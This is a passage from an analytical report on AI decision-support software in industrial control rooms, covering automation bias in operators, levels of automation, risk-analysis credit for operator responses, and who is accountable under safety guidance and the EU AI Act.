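The evidence that AI advice reduced workload is also weaker than the researchers' conclusions suggest. Participants who had AI advice felt less frustrated, but their overall workload scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), and the drop in their heart rate was of borderline significance.

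These papers largely analyse the same participants, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also don't always agree. The earlier version of Abbas and colleagues' paper rates overall performance higher without AI, while the published version rates it higher with AI.

### Was the advice ever wrong?

Abbas and colleagues treated the software's recommendations as "ideally optimal" and measured how far participants departed from them, so any departure counted as an error by definition. They did not test deliberately wrong advice.

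According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues' account of the software, its advice was wrong at first in two cases. When the nitrogen supply failed, the software first diagnosed a fault in the control valve, because a stuck valve would also explain the low flow. Ten seconds later the flow was still low, so it changed its diagnosis to the supply and recommended the backup. In the alarm flood, it first advised adjusting the cooling water by hand in another part of the plant. When this did not work, it told the participant to call the supervisor. The scenario led all participants through these same steps, so the AI group was no worse off than the others.

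Both cases show that software of this kind can produce a wrong diagnosis that fits the readings, then recommend an action that would suit that fault but doesn't help with the real one. Here the software corrected the diagnosis quickly because the next readings contradicted it. If a failed sensor had kept giving readings that fit the wrong diagnosis, the advice would have stayed wrong until a person noticed. The experiment gives no estimate of how often someone would have noticed.

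### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as opening a valve because the panel recommends it even though the trend shows that the level is already too high. An omission error is missing a problem, such as a rising level, because the automation did not flag it. An experiment can detect omission errors only if it includes problems that the automation misses.

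*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measures commission errors among experts. In the study, 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. In each round they had limited time for half of the images.

The AI improved the pathologists' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, a pathologist who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%, according to a 2012 review that Rosbach and colleagues cite. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. If clinicians would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

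The 7% excludes cases in which the pathologist was already wrong and the AI confirmed the mistake, as well as problems that an AI fails to flag. Calculating such a figure also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. In a control room, the advice usually appears before the operator has recorded any judgement, so no one can tell from the logs whether it changed the operator's mind.

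People can also give advice too much weight without accepting it completely. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own initial estimate. Giving a second opinion half the weight is often reasonable, but it becomes a problem when the person gives the same weight to advice that is plainly wrong.

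Time pressure made the AI's estimate more influential. Pathologists who were short of time did not switch from right to wrong more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. An equivalent plant operator would accept bad set-points no more often during an upset than on a quiet shift, but would move the valve further each time.

The effort needed to disagree with the AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. For a console operator, following advice may take one command, while rejecting it means opening several trends and finding another explanation. The difference in effort is greatest when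 many alarms need attention at once.

A recommendation can also change the order in which people think. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied 32 professional pilots who had to choose an alternative airport after an emergency or other problem. Some versions of the software recommended airports. Another only marked possible limitations at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. The researchers worried that a recommendation makes people reason backwards, from the suggested answer to reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Pilots with the continuous information thought more about matters outside the system's limits. They also decided faster when the software combined that information with recommendations.

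An operator who reads "close the inlet valve" may check whether closing it seems safe without asking why the level is rising. Human advice can have the same effect, as it did on Line 6B, where an analyst's diagnosis misled the control room.

### Are experts less easily misled?

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their own unaided judgement. They also cite a study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when the software disagreed. Experts have more knowledge to check the advice against. For example, a console operator who has run a column for fifteen years may know that a certain flow meter reads low in cold weather, which the software may not account for.

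However, an operator's confidence is not a reliable sign that they reached a judgement independently of the AI. The pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and an operator may likewise feel sure of a judgement because the AI's advice matches it.

Research on other kinds of expert is divided on whether they show automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of people making sense of data or decisions with AI. It found disagreement about domain experts even among studies of similar systems, which offered one recommendation for the person to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions partly to poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic context, and too little testing with intended users. They add that overloaded users might accept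 everything or stop using the AI altogether, but they could not explain why users did one rather than the other.

Zhang and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that explaining an AI's advice can encourage blind trust in it, even among people who know the field.

The formaldehyde experiment offers only weak evidence about how experience affects operators' use of AI advice. Abbas and colleagues looked closely at six participants from the AI group. The one with the most industry knowledge preferred the written procedures, and the one with the least ignored them and followed the AI. But across the experiment, participants who were more familiar with control rooms tended to use the AI's suggestions more. Participants rated their own knowledge and familiarity, and most were students. The participant who preferred the procedures failed, and gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant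 who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person thought the AI would have done better. Such a participant might be more inclined to follow the advice next time, whether or not it was right.

### From students to working operators

The AI would probably also help experienced operators respond faster to the simpler faults, but by less than it helped the students. Anyone gets a head start from advice that names a fault before the alarm goes off. But an experienced operator would recognise a stuck nitrogen valve sooner than a student with a procedure to read, so the advice would save less time. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* lists its participants' lack of real control-room experience as a limitation.

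Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 study of decision support for nuclear plants, in which software that identified the right procedure cut both errors and decision time by 25%. This study has the same weakness as the earlier research, because its 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds like those of new operators. The results are therefore better evidence about trainees than about experienced crews.

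The finding from the alarm flood may transfer better, because it seems to depend on how much one person can do at once. Experience helps an operator decide which alarms to ignore, but the Toledo crew were working operators, and they also fell behind. A panel that keeps changing its recommendation gives operators more to read.

Automation bias is the hardest part to predict, because working conditions could push it either way. Operators know things about their plant that the software does not, and they have to live with the result of a wrong action, which could make them less willing to accept bad advice. But they also use the same system for months, and may see a hundred good recommendations before the first bad one, on a night shift when nothing else has happened for hours. The students had three runs of 15 to 18 minutes, with a fault one minute after the start, and they knew something would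 go wrong. None of these experiments reproduced the long record of good advice that would make trusting the next recommendation seem reasonable.

Experience may also protect operators least in rare upsets. Operators gain it mainly from normal running and common faults, and few people on the crew have seen the rare upsets in which the advice matters most. Time is also short then, and the pathologists, who were experts in their task, gave the AI more weight when they had to hurry.

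## Does advisory status mean that a human decides?

An advisory output has no effect on the plant until a person acts on it. But when an operator approves a recommendation because there is no time left to question it, the software has determined the action. The log would look the same if the operator had studied the trends for five minutes and agreed.

### From information to autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could share control of an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors with a computer. They set out a ten-level scale that runs from a person making every choice to the computer acting without asking and reporting what it did only if its program calls for it.

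Five steps cover most control-room software. Suppose a model forecasts that steam pressure will drop and trip a compressor, as at Port Arthur, and that cutting steam to some tank heaters would prevent it.

| Step | What the software does | If the operator does nothing | Level on the 1978 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Displays a forecast that the compressor will trip in 12 minutes | The heaters stay on | 1 |
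| Recommends | Also displays advice to cut the steam to the heaters | The heaters stay on | 2 to 4 |
| Acts after approval | Closes the heater valve once the operator approves | The heaters stay on | 5 |
| Acts unless stopped | Closes the valve in two minutes unless the operator cancels | The heaters go off | 6 |
| Acts alone | Closes the valve, and may or may not report it | The heaters go off | 7 to 10 |

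A supplier can fairly call a system at any of the first three steps advisory, because it changes nothing in the plant unless the operator acts. At the fourth step, the software counts a lack of response as agreement, even when the operator is busy elsewhere.

A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The word "advisory" describes only the last stage. A system could choose which of two thousand readings to display, work out the cause of a fault and settle on one response without human input, and it would still be advisory if the operator had to close the valve.

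### What an operator needs in order to decide

To make a real decision about the heaters, the operator needs time, information that does not come from the model, the skill to interpret it, the authority to act, and a usable alternative to the advice.

British guidance on tank overflows covers much of this question, although it deals with ordinary alarms. After the Buncefield fuel depot exploded in 2005, regulators and industry formed a joint group to improve standards. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) divides the response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. The operator has to finish all four before the process passes "the point of no return".

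Operators' competence is harder to maintain when a site is well run. The group points out that these operators may never have faced the situation before, and will know how to respond only if training or drills have covered it. The heater recommendation may look sensible to an operator who has never seen what happens to the tanks when they cool.

An operator may lack the authority to act even when the technical answer is clear. Automation World's *Industrial AI's Next Challenge Is Deciding Who Makes The Decision?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which AI predicts the failure of a critical machine. Maintenance wants to stop it, production has orders to fill, spare parts are three days away, and finance wants to know which option is cheaper. An operator who must wait for these departments to agree can't decide within 12 minutes. The Process Safety Leadership Group likewise advises caution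 about relying on an alarm if the operator might have to consult a supervisor before acting. Even operators with formal authority may not use it. Enbridge's operators could stop a pipeline at any time, but on the night of the Line 6B rupture the operator left the judgement to others.

The alternative also has to be possible in the plant's condition that night. If the heaters are the only steam users that the operator can cut, the operator can only take the advice or let the compressor trip. That is still a choice, but a poor one if letting the tanks cool would block a line.

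### When the model chooses what the operator sees

Emerson's Alarm Insight Agent ranks alarms during an alarm flood. Ranking changes nothing in the plant, but an operator facing forty alarms will probably start at the top. If the operator has time for only five, and the software places the critical alarm among the first five in 95% of floods, then in the other 5% the operator never reaches that alarm and makes no decision about it.

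*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes the same mechanism in the choice of a career or course of study. A person can remain responsible for the final decision even though the system has already shifted their attention and confidence. Ji's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it cannot show how often this happens in a control room.

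Some filtering is unavoidable, and it can help, as it did in the alarm flood of the formaldehyde experiment. A team can inspect a fixed filter beforehand, and operators can learn what it hides, but a learned ranking may put the same alarm first on Monday and twentieth on Thursday because other readings have changed. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, wants plants that shelve or suppress alarms to have controls that bring them back when they become relevant. A ranking leaves every alarm on the list, so a plant could satisfy such a rule even if the operator had no practical chance of reading a low-ranked alarm.

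### When time runs out

Suppose the forecast gives 12 minutes' warning of the compressor trip. The operator needs 5 minutes to find out why the pressure is falling and whether the heaters are the right load to cut. Once the valve closes, the steam pressure takes 4 minutes to recover. That leaves:

12 − 5 − 4 = 3 minutes

The operator has to notice the forecast, choose a response and send the command in those three minutes, which is feasible on a quiet shift.

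An alarm flood can use up the three minutes before the operator has read the forecast. At the Toledo refinery, 55 alarms reached the console in the seven minutes between the high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum and the operator's radio call. The same delay here would leave five minutes before the trip. The steam needs four of them, so the operator would have one minute for a five-minute diagnosis, which is enough time to approve the recommendation but far too little to check it.

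If the operator does nothing, a system that only gives advice would let the compressor trip, while one that acts unless stopped would turn off the heaters. The designer chose between those outcomes when setting the default.

Advice that names the cause could cut the diagnosis from five minutes to one. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants with AI advice did act much sooner on the two simpler faults. But the operator saves those four minutes by accepting the software's diagnosis instead of working out the cause, which was also how they would have checked whether the software was wrong. The plant therefore can't count those minutes as both time saved and time for human review.

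The five minutes should be the time a slow response takes, not a typical one. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that people who carry out risk studies tend to find the right response obvious and so allow little time for it. It tells them to consider new operators and experienced ones who have never seen the alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* likewise says that alarm limits should leave time for the defined response before the situation gets worse.

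Few published warning times leave much margin. In Honeywell's pilot projects, predictions came 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm on average, so some came later. If the operator again needs 5 minutes to diagnose the problem and the process needs 4 to respond, preventing the alarm takes 9 minutes. The average warning would then be between 4 minutes too short and 1 minute longer than needed. An operator who only wants to prevent the shutdown that would follow the alarm has longer, because the alarm itself should leave time to respond.

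Where a person has too little time to respond, engineers have long automated the response. The tank's safety system shuts the inlet valve at 95% without operator approval. After the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, HSE concluded that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control system alarm (quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*). Removing the operator from a fast decision can therefore be good design. Problems arise when the operator nominally keeps the decision and an automatic safeguard therefore seems unnecessary.

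### When the only check is the model's own data

Suppose the pressure transmitter on the steam line starts to read low, and the model forecasts a dip. The operator opens the pressure trend, which slopes downwards, and then the list of sensors behind the forecast, where steam pressure comes first. Both support the forecast, because all three depend on the same faulty transmitter. A second transmitter, or a call to the boiler house, would give the operator a reason to doubt the forecast.

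The Process Safety Leadership Group has a scale for this problem, written for people who check each other's work. Dependency is complete if there is no good reason why the checker should find a mistake that the first person missed. It is high if the checker can work out the right action separately but will probably make the same error, and moderate if the same error is less likely. It is low only if the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to reveal errors. The group says a plant that is in doubt should claim no risk reduction from the check.

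An operator who has only the model's data may still catch faulty reasoning, such as advice to cut the steam to a heater that is already off. Suppose that half of 100 wrong recommendations come from bad readings and half from bad reasoning, and that the operator catches 80% of the errors that the available information could reveal. The operator would catch 80 errors with independent readings but only 40 with the model's data alone, all of them errors of reasoning.

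The group also warns that people may take less care if they know somebody will check their work. With advisory software, engineers might accept a less reliable model because the operator will review its output, and the operator might review that output less closely because the engineers have validated the model.

Experion Cognition can replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. That value may be the best available estimate, but an operator who doesn't know about the substitution could use it to check the software's advice, and take one model output as confirmation of another.

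Showing operators what automation is doing helps only in some cases. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that displays designed to do this improved performance when the software controlled individual components. A third experiment, with software that took over steps of a procedure, did not reproduce the benefit. They advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that works like an agent, the kind suppliers are now bringing into control rooms.

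### When refusing takes more work than accepting

Approving the heater recommendation might take ten seconds. To reject it responsibly, the operator has to open several trends, phone the boiler house and enter a reason, which might take three minutes. Accepting all twenty recommendations in a shift would take just over three minutes, while rejecting them all would take an hour. An operator with twenty minutes to spare could reject at most five and accept the rest, even if eight were wrong.

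This bias can occur without misplaced trust in the software. An operator could believe that a third of the recommendations are poor and still approve most of them, because the plant has not given operators time to do anything else.

The imbalance is reversed if the operator has to carry out the advice by hand. Following a recommendation to adjust six valves in sequence takes much more effort than ignoring it. Moving from the second step in the table to the third can therefore mean that operators who tended to ignore the advice now tend to approve it, even though a supplier might present the change as a small convenience.

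### Evidence that operators still decide

None of this shows that operators generally follow the software's recommendations. Many of the students in the simulated plants ignored unreliable alarms, sometimes nearly all of them. One participant in the formaldehyde experiment preferred the written procedures to the AI's advice and failed. The pathologists did better overall with an AI's estimates, and wrong advice changed a right answer in only 7% of cases.

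Rejecting advice is not a virtue in itself. Suppose the software gives 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right.

- An operator who accepts all of them gets 950 right.
- An operator who rejects 200 at random, and is right 80% of the time when working alone, gets 920 right.
- An operator who rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones gets 961 right, assuming that each rejection of wrong advice leads to the correct action and each rejection of right advice to a mistake.

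The second operator shows the most independence but has the worst results. The third improves on the software's advice by telling good advice from bad, which requires time and independent information.

Researchers disagree about how far automation erodes that ability. According to the "lumberjack" model, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off, and they consider the evidence for it weak in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment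 had not properly tested the model. It is therefore possible, but not established, that working operators perform better than students when automation fails.

Operators have always followed written procedures and instructions from supervisors, and few people would say that a procedure had taken the decision away from them. When experts approve guidance in advance, as at Chevron, a person has decided, but it isn't the person at the console, and the decision was made without seeing the conditions the operator now faces. A recommendation that software composes during an upset has had no such review, so if the operator can't examine it, no human has judged whether it is right.

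### What a risk calculation can credit

The difference matters most where a plant counts on the operator to prevent an accident. Many plants estimate accident frequencies with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An engineer takes the frequency of an initial fault and multiplies it by the probability that each protection layer will fail when needed. Suppose a fault that could overfill a tank occurs once in ten years, the response to the high-level alarm fails one time in ten, and a separate automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred:

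0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

This amounts to one overflow in 10,000 years.

Safety calculations usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. HSE gives this as the typical figure for a well-designed system, and says that a plant might achieve one in a hundred at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures are conventions, and a particular crew may do better or worse. For an ordinary alarm, the Process Safety Leadership Group accepts no failure rate lower than one in ten, and suggests a higher one if operators will be under time pressure. To claim a lower rate, a plant has to show that the whole arrangement, including the operator, meets the standard for safety instrumented systems.

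The Process Safety Leadership Group lists conditions for even the ordinary credit, including a documented and well-practised response, an operator who is always present, and a high-priority alarm that is easy to spot among others. The sensor and the operator's action must also be independent of the initial fault and of the other protection layers.

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives three reasons why the regulator would refuse the credit: the operator depends on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, the operator's response uses the same final equipment as another layer, or the operator has other demands on their time. The second reason applies to the tank in the earlier example, because the operator responds to the alarm by closing the same inlet valve that the safety system closes at 95%. If that valve sticks,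 both layers fail. The plant would need a different response, such as stopping the delivery upstream, before it could multiply the two probabilities.

Chambers also notes that claims often address only whether someone will detect the hazard, when a layer has to "detect – think – do". A supplier's accuracy figure covers only detection. If a model detects 80% of events and the operator responds correctly to 90% of those, the layer works for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of events and fails for 28%.

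| Model detects | Operator responds correctly | Layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 16% | 87% |

With an 80% detection rate, the failure rate is at least 20%, so even a perfect operator could not reach the usual one in ten. The last row uses the response rate of the students who knew that only 10% of their alarms were true and could not check them. A plant operator who can check alarms would probably do much better, but the 90% in the third row assumes that false alarms have not changed the response rate at all. If the model replaced the high-level alarm in the calculation above, a 28% failure rate would raise the expected frequency of an overflow to one in about 3,600 years.

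More often, a plant will keep the alarm and add the model as an earlier warning. The same operator responds to both, so their failures may not be independent, and the plant can't simply multiply the two failure rates, 0.28 × 0.1, to claim that both will fail only 2.8% of the time. Suppose the alarm's equipment never fails, so that its 10% failure rate comes entirely from the operator, and that an operator who is too overloaded to answer the model's warning will also miss the alarm. Both then fail 10% of the time, the same rate as for the alarm alone. The earlier warning may still help by giving the operator longer to respond, but the plant would need evidence of that before claiming a lower risk.

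Recommendations that change are particularly hard to count as a safeguard. HSE, drawing on EEMUA's guide, expects the written response to a safety-related alarm to be "simple, obvious and invariant". In the formaldehyde experiment, the recommended cooling setting rose and fell during the alarm flood. Advice that a language model writes afresh each time would raise the same problem, unless the model could choose only from responses the plant had already approved.

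Automating the response wouldn't avoid these limits. HSE requires a credited alarm function to include an operator response that is "not automated", so software that closes the valve itself does not count as one. Chambers says that if the software runs as part of the ordinary control system, the plant can claim a risk reduction of less than ten for it, and it must again be independent of whatever has failed.

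### Control rooms sold as autonomous

Some suppliers have stopped describing their products as purely advisory. The best documented case is a project by Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. They announced it in June 2025 as the industry's first AI-driven control room designed for full-scale operation in real time, according to *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025). *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that Borouge declared the proof of concept a success in January 2026, after trials in 2025. Because of that result, Honeywell launched Experion Cognition in June 2026, with sales due to begin in the third quarter.

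Honeywell's launch announcement describes a platform that makes both "recommendations and automated decisions" and can act on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies. These functions span the second to the fifth step in the table above. Honeywell doesn't specify which actions need approval, which ones an operator can stop, and which ones the software takes alone, details that would matter more to an operator at Ruwais than the word "autonomous".

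The announcement is also inconsistent about how mature the technology is. The head of Honeywell's automation business says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", while the company calls the Ruwais project a proof of concept and says Borouge will continue to demonstrate the potential of autonomous operations. Honeywell reports "potential" for a significant increase in efficiency but gives no figures for how often the software acted, how often operators overruled it or how often it was wrong.

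Honeywell plans to keep operators but change their job. The company expects each operator to have wider responsibilities, and expects less experienced people to run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Both changes could make operators less able to question the software. An operator who looks after more equipment has less time for each problem, and one with less experience has less knowledge of the plant with which to judge a recommendation. Honeywell could answer that agents will resolve most abnormal situations early, leaving fewer problems for operators to handle. That argument is reasonable for routine disturbances if the agents work that well.

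It is weaker for unusual ones. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. At Ruwais, an operator might handle fewer upsets in a year and so get less practice, while the remaining upsets would tend to be the harder ones that the agents could not resolve.

Other suppliers are moving in the same direction at different speeds. Emerson says its agents for power and water plants act only with human approval, which puts them no higher than the third step. Waters reports in *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC* that Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, promoted autonomous technologies at the ADIPEC energy exhibition in Abu Dhabi in 2026. A plant that buys from several suppliers could have software at three different steps on one console, so its operators would need to know what will happen if they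 do nothing about each message.

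## Who is accountable for an acknowledged alarm?

After an accident, people want to know who was responsible, and the name beside the acknowledgement is an easy place to start. But "the person responsible" can mean the person whose job it was to respond, the one who is legally liable, or the one who gets the blame, and these may be different people.

In the case of the compressor that tripped at 03:40, the console operator and an engineer at a remote monitoring centre had each left the alert to the other. The plant had not made either of them responsible for responding. Legal liability for the lost production would depend largely on the contract between the plant and the monitoring centre. People would probably blame the engineer first, whose name is in the log beside the warning, although the engineer could not start the standby machine.

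If someone is hurt, the company is usually the first to face liability under safety law. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, while employees have a narrower duty to take reasonable care. The US control-room rule for pipelines also places its duties on the company. A company can therefore break the law even if no individual employee was careless.

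### What an acknowledgement proves

People generally hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have done something about it. An acknowledgement is limited evidence of knowledge. It shows that the alarm reached a console and that a person or some software acknowledged it there. An operator who acknowledged an alarm will find it hard to argue that the system never displayed it.

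Whether the operator should have understood the alarm depends on what the plant had taught them about it. The tank's high-level alarm has a documented cause, consequence and response, so an investigator can fairly say that a trained operator should have known to close the inlet valve within eight minutes. If a model alarm reads "anomaly score 3.1, unit 4" and the plant has never documented a response, the acknowledgement shows only that the operator saw a high number. Neither acknowledgement shows whether the operator had the time, independent information and authority to make a real decision.

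An acknowledgement can also be evidence against the company. In many legal systems, courts can treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, so a log entry showing that an operator had a warning at 02:10 may be evidence that the company had it too. A plant that makes its operators acknowledge every model alert in order to protect itself could end up with a long record of warnings it did not act on.

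### How investigators divided responsibility at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators spent the next few hours trying to stabilise the plant. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which is meant to burn off gas, and early that afternoon about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

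According to HSE's guidance on alarm handling, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had acknowledged all 275, they would have appeared from the log to know about every problem in the unit. But they could not have read the alarms properly at that rate, let alone worked out that the valve indication was false.

The investigators did not treat the accident as mainly the operators' failure. The table lists the causes given in the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, with an added last column naming the people who could most plausibly have prevented each one.

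| What went wrong | How HSE classed it | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The valve was shut but showed as open, and maintenance was inadequate | Control systems and maintenance procedures | Maintenance staff and their managers |
| The company modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences | Plant modification | Engineers and managers |
| The screens gave no overview of the process, and there were too many alarms | Control room design | Control-system designers and managers |
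| Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down | Emergency procedures and training | Operators and supervisors that day, and whoever trained them |

Only the last row concerns a decision made during the upset, and even for that decision HSE pointed to procedures and training, which the company provides. HSE did not excuse the decision to keep running. But it found that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective, so the people who designed and approved the alarm system shared responsibility for that response.

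Safety investigators look for causes that a company can fix, so they tend to focus on design and management. Their findings don't settle how much blame an individual deserves, and journalists or a court may ask different questions.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had limited control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the operator instead protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

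One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. The press nevertheless blamed human error in its headlines. A presidential commission described problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

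The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how certification can direct blame towards people. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A handover can therefore go badly without any recognised fault in the autopilot, so only the pilots can be blamed.

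A plant could reason the same way about advisory software. Suppose the specification requires the model to display a recommendation and the operator to confirm it. If the model displays a wrong recommendation one minute before the deadline and the operator confirms it, the software has met its specification and the log contains a human error.

Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame instead of the operator. This happened in the 1980s, after a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Elish suggests this was because months of inquiry had already identified the cause before the accidents became widely known, and because the technician could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. An operator who has acknowledged an alarm lacks that second protection, because the log appears to prove that they were warned.

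Elish's argument is based on a few famous accidents and how the press, mostly in the United States, covered them. It is about perceived blame, not legal liability, and it can't show how common the pattern is. The official investigations of Milford Haven, Line 6B and the Toledo fire all examined causes well beyond the operators' actions. Having limited control also doesn't mean having none, and by Elish's own account, the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

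There is also a good argument for naming a responsible person, because people who know a task is theirs are more likely to do it. The compressor example and the Enbridge rupture both show what can happen when everyone leaves the judgement to someone else. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

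The two positions are compatible because they concern different moments. Naming an owner before the alarm sounds can make that person more careful, provided they have the means to act. Afterwards, blaming the person who acknowledged it does little to encourage care if they could not have changed the outcome. It may also do harm, because operators who expect every acknowledgement to count against them have a reason to delay it or to spend time during an upset defending themselves in the log.

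### Guidance from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine government agencies from seven countries issued the guidance in December 2025, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart.

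That sentence rules out blaming the software, but it does not specify which humans are responsible. The guidance adds that humans make the tools for oversight and safety, so "humans" includes more people than the operator on shift. It tells plants to define roles for everyone who develops, deploys, runs or maintains an AI system, including data owners, model developers and users, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. It also calls for senior leadership to commit to governing AI and for vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice.

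CISA and its partners recommend recording AI decisions under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines. This would keep an investigator from blaming the operator for something the software did. That identity does not show who approved the software or its settings, so plant management also has to know which person or team is accountable for the software.

The agencies want plants to log the inputs and outputs as well, with timestamps. These records would let an investigator reconstruct what the operator saw before accepting a recommendation.

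The guidance announced in NSA (2025) distinguishes software that recommends actions from software that directly influences control. It calls for more caution with the second, because problems can escalate before operators notice. For recommendations, it suggests using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. That suits advice to replace a bearing next month, but a formal change review takes too long when a compressor will trip in 12 minutes. NSA's announcement summarised this part of the guidance as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions.

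The agencies also judged that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, citing unreliability and invented information. They wrote this before the much more capable models of late 2026, so they were not assessing current systems. Greater capability addresses only part of the concern, because a plant would still need to know when a model fails, and CISA notes that auditors may find it hard to trace why a model gave a particular answer.

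The guidance imposes no duty on plants or anyone else, because it describes all actions under it as voluntary. A regulator or court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

### What the EU AI Act requires of people and companies

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. In a control room, the deployer is normally the company that runs the plant.

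Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Article sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, although people can hardly oversee a system effectively without enough time.

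Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the system may present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider. Employers must inform affected workers before starting to use such a system. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

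These duties bear on the moral crumple zone because a company that names an operator as the overseer without giving that person authority to reject the advice has failed in its own duty. The Act does not make the overseer personally liable for every wrong output, though national law still decides whether an individual was negligent.

### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

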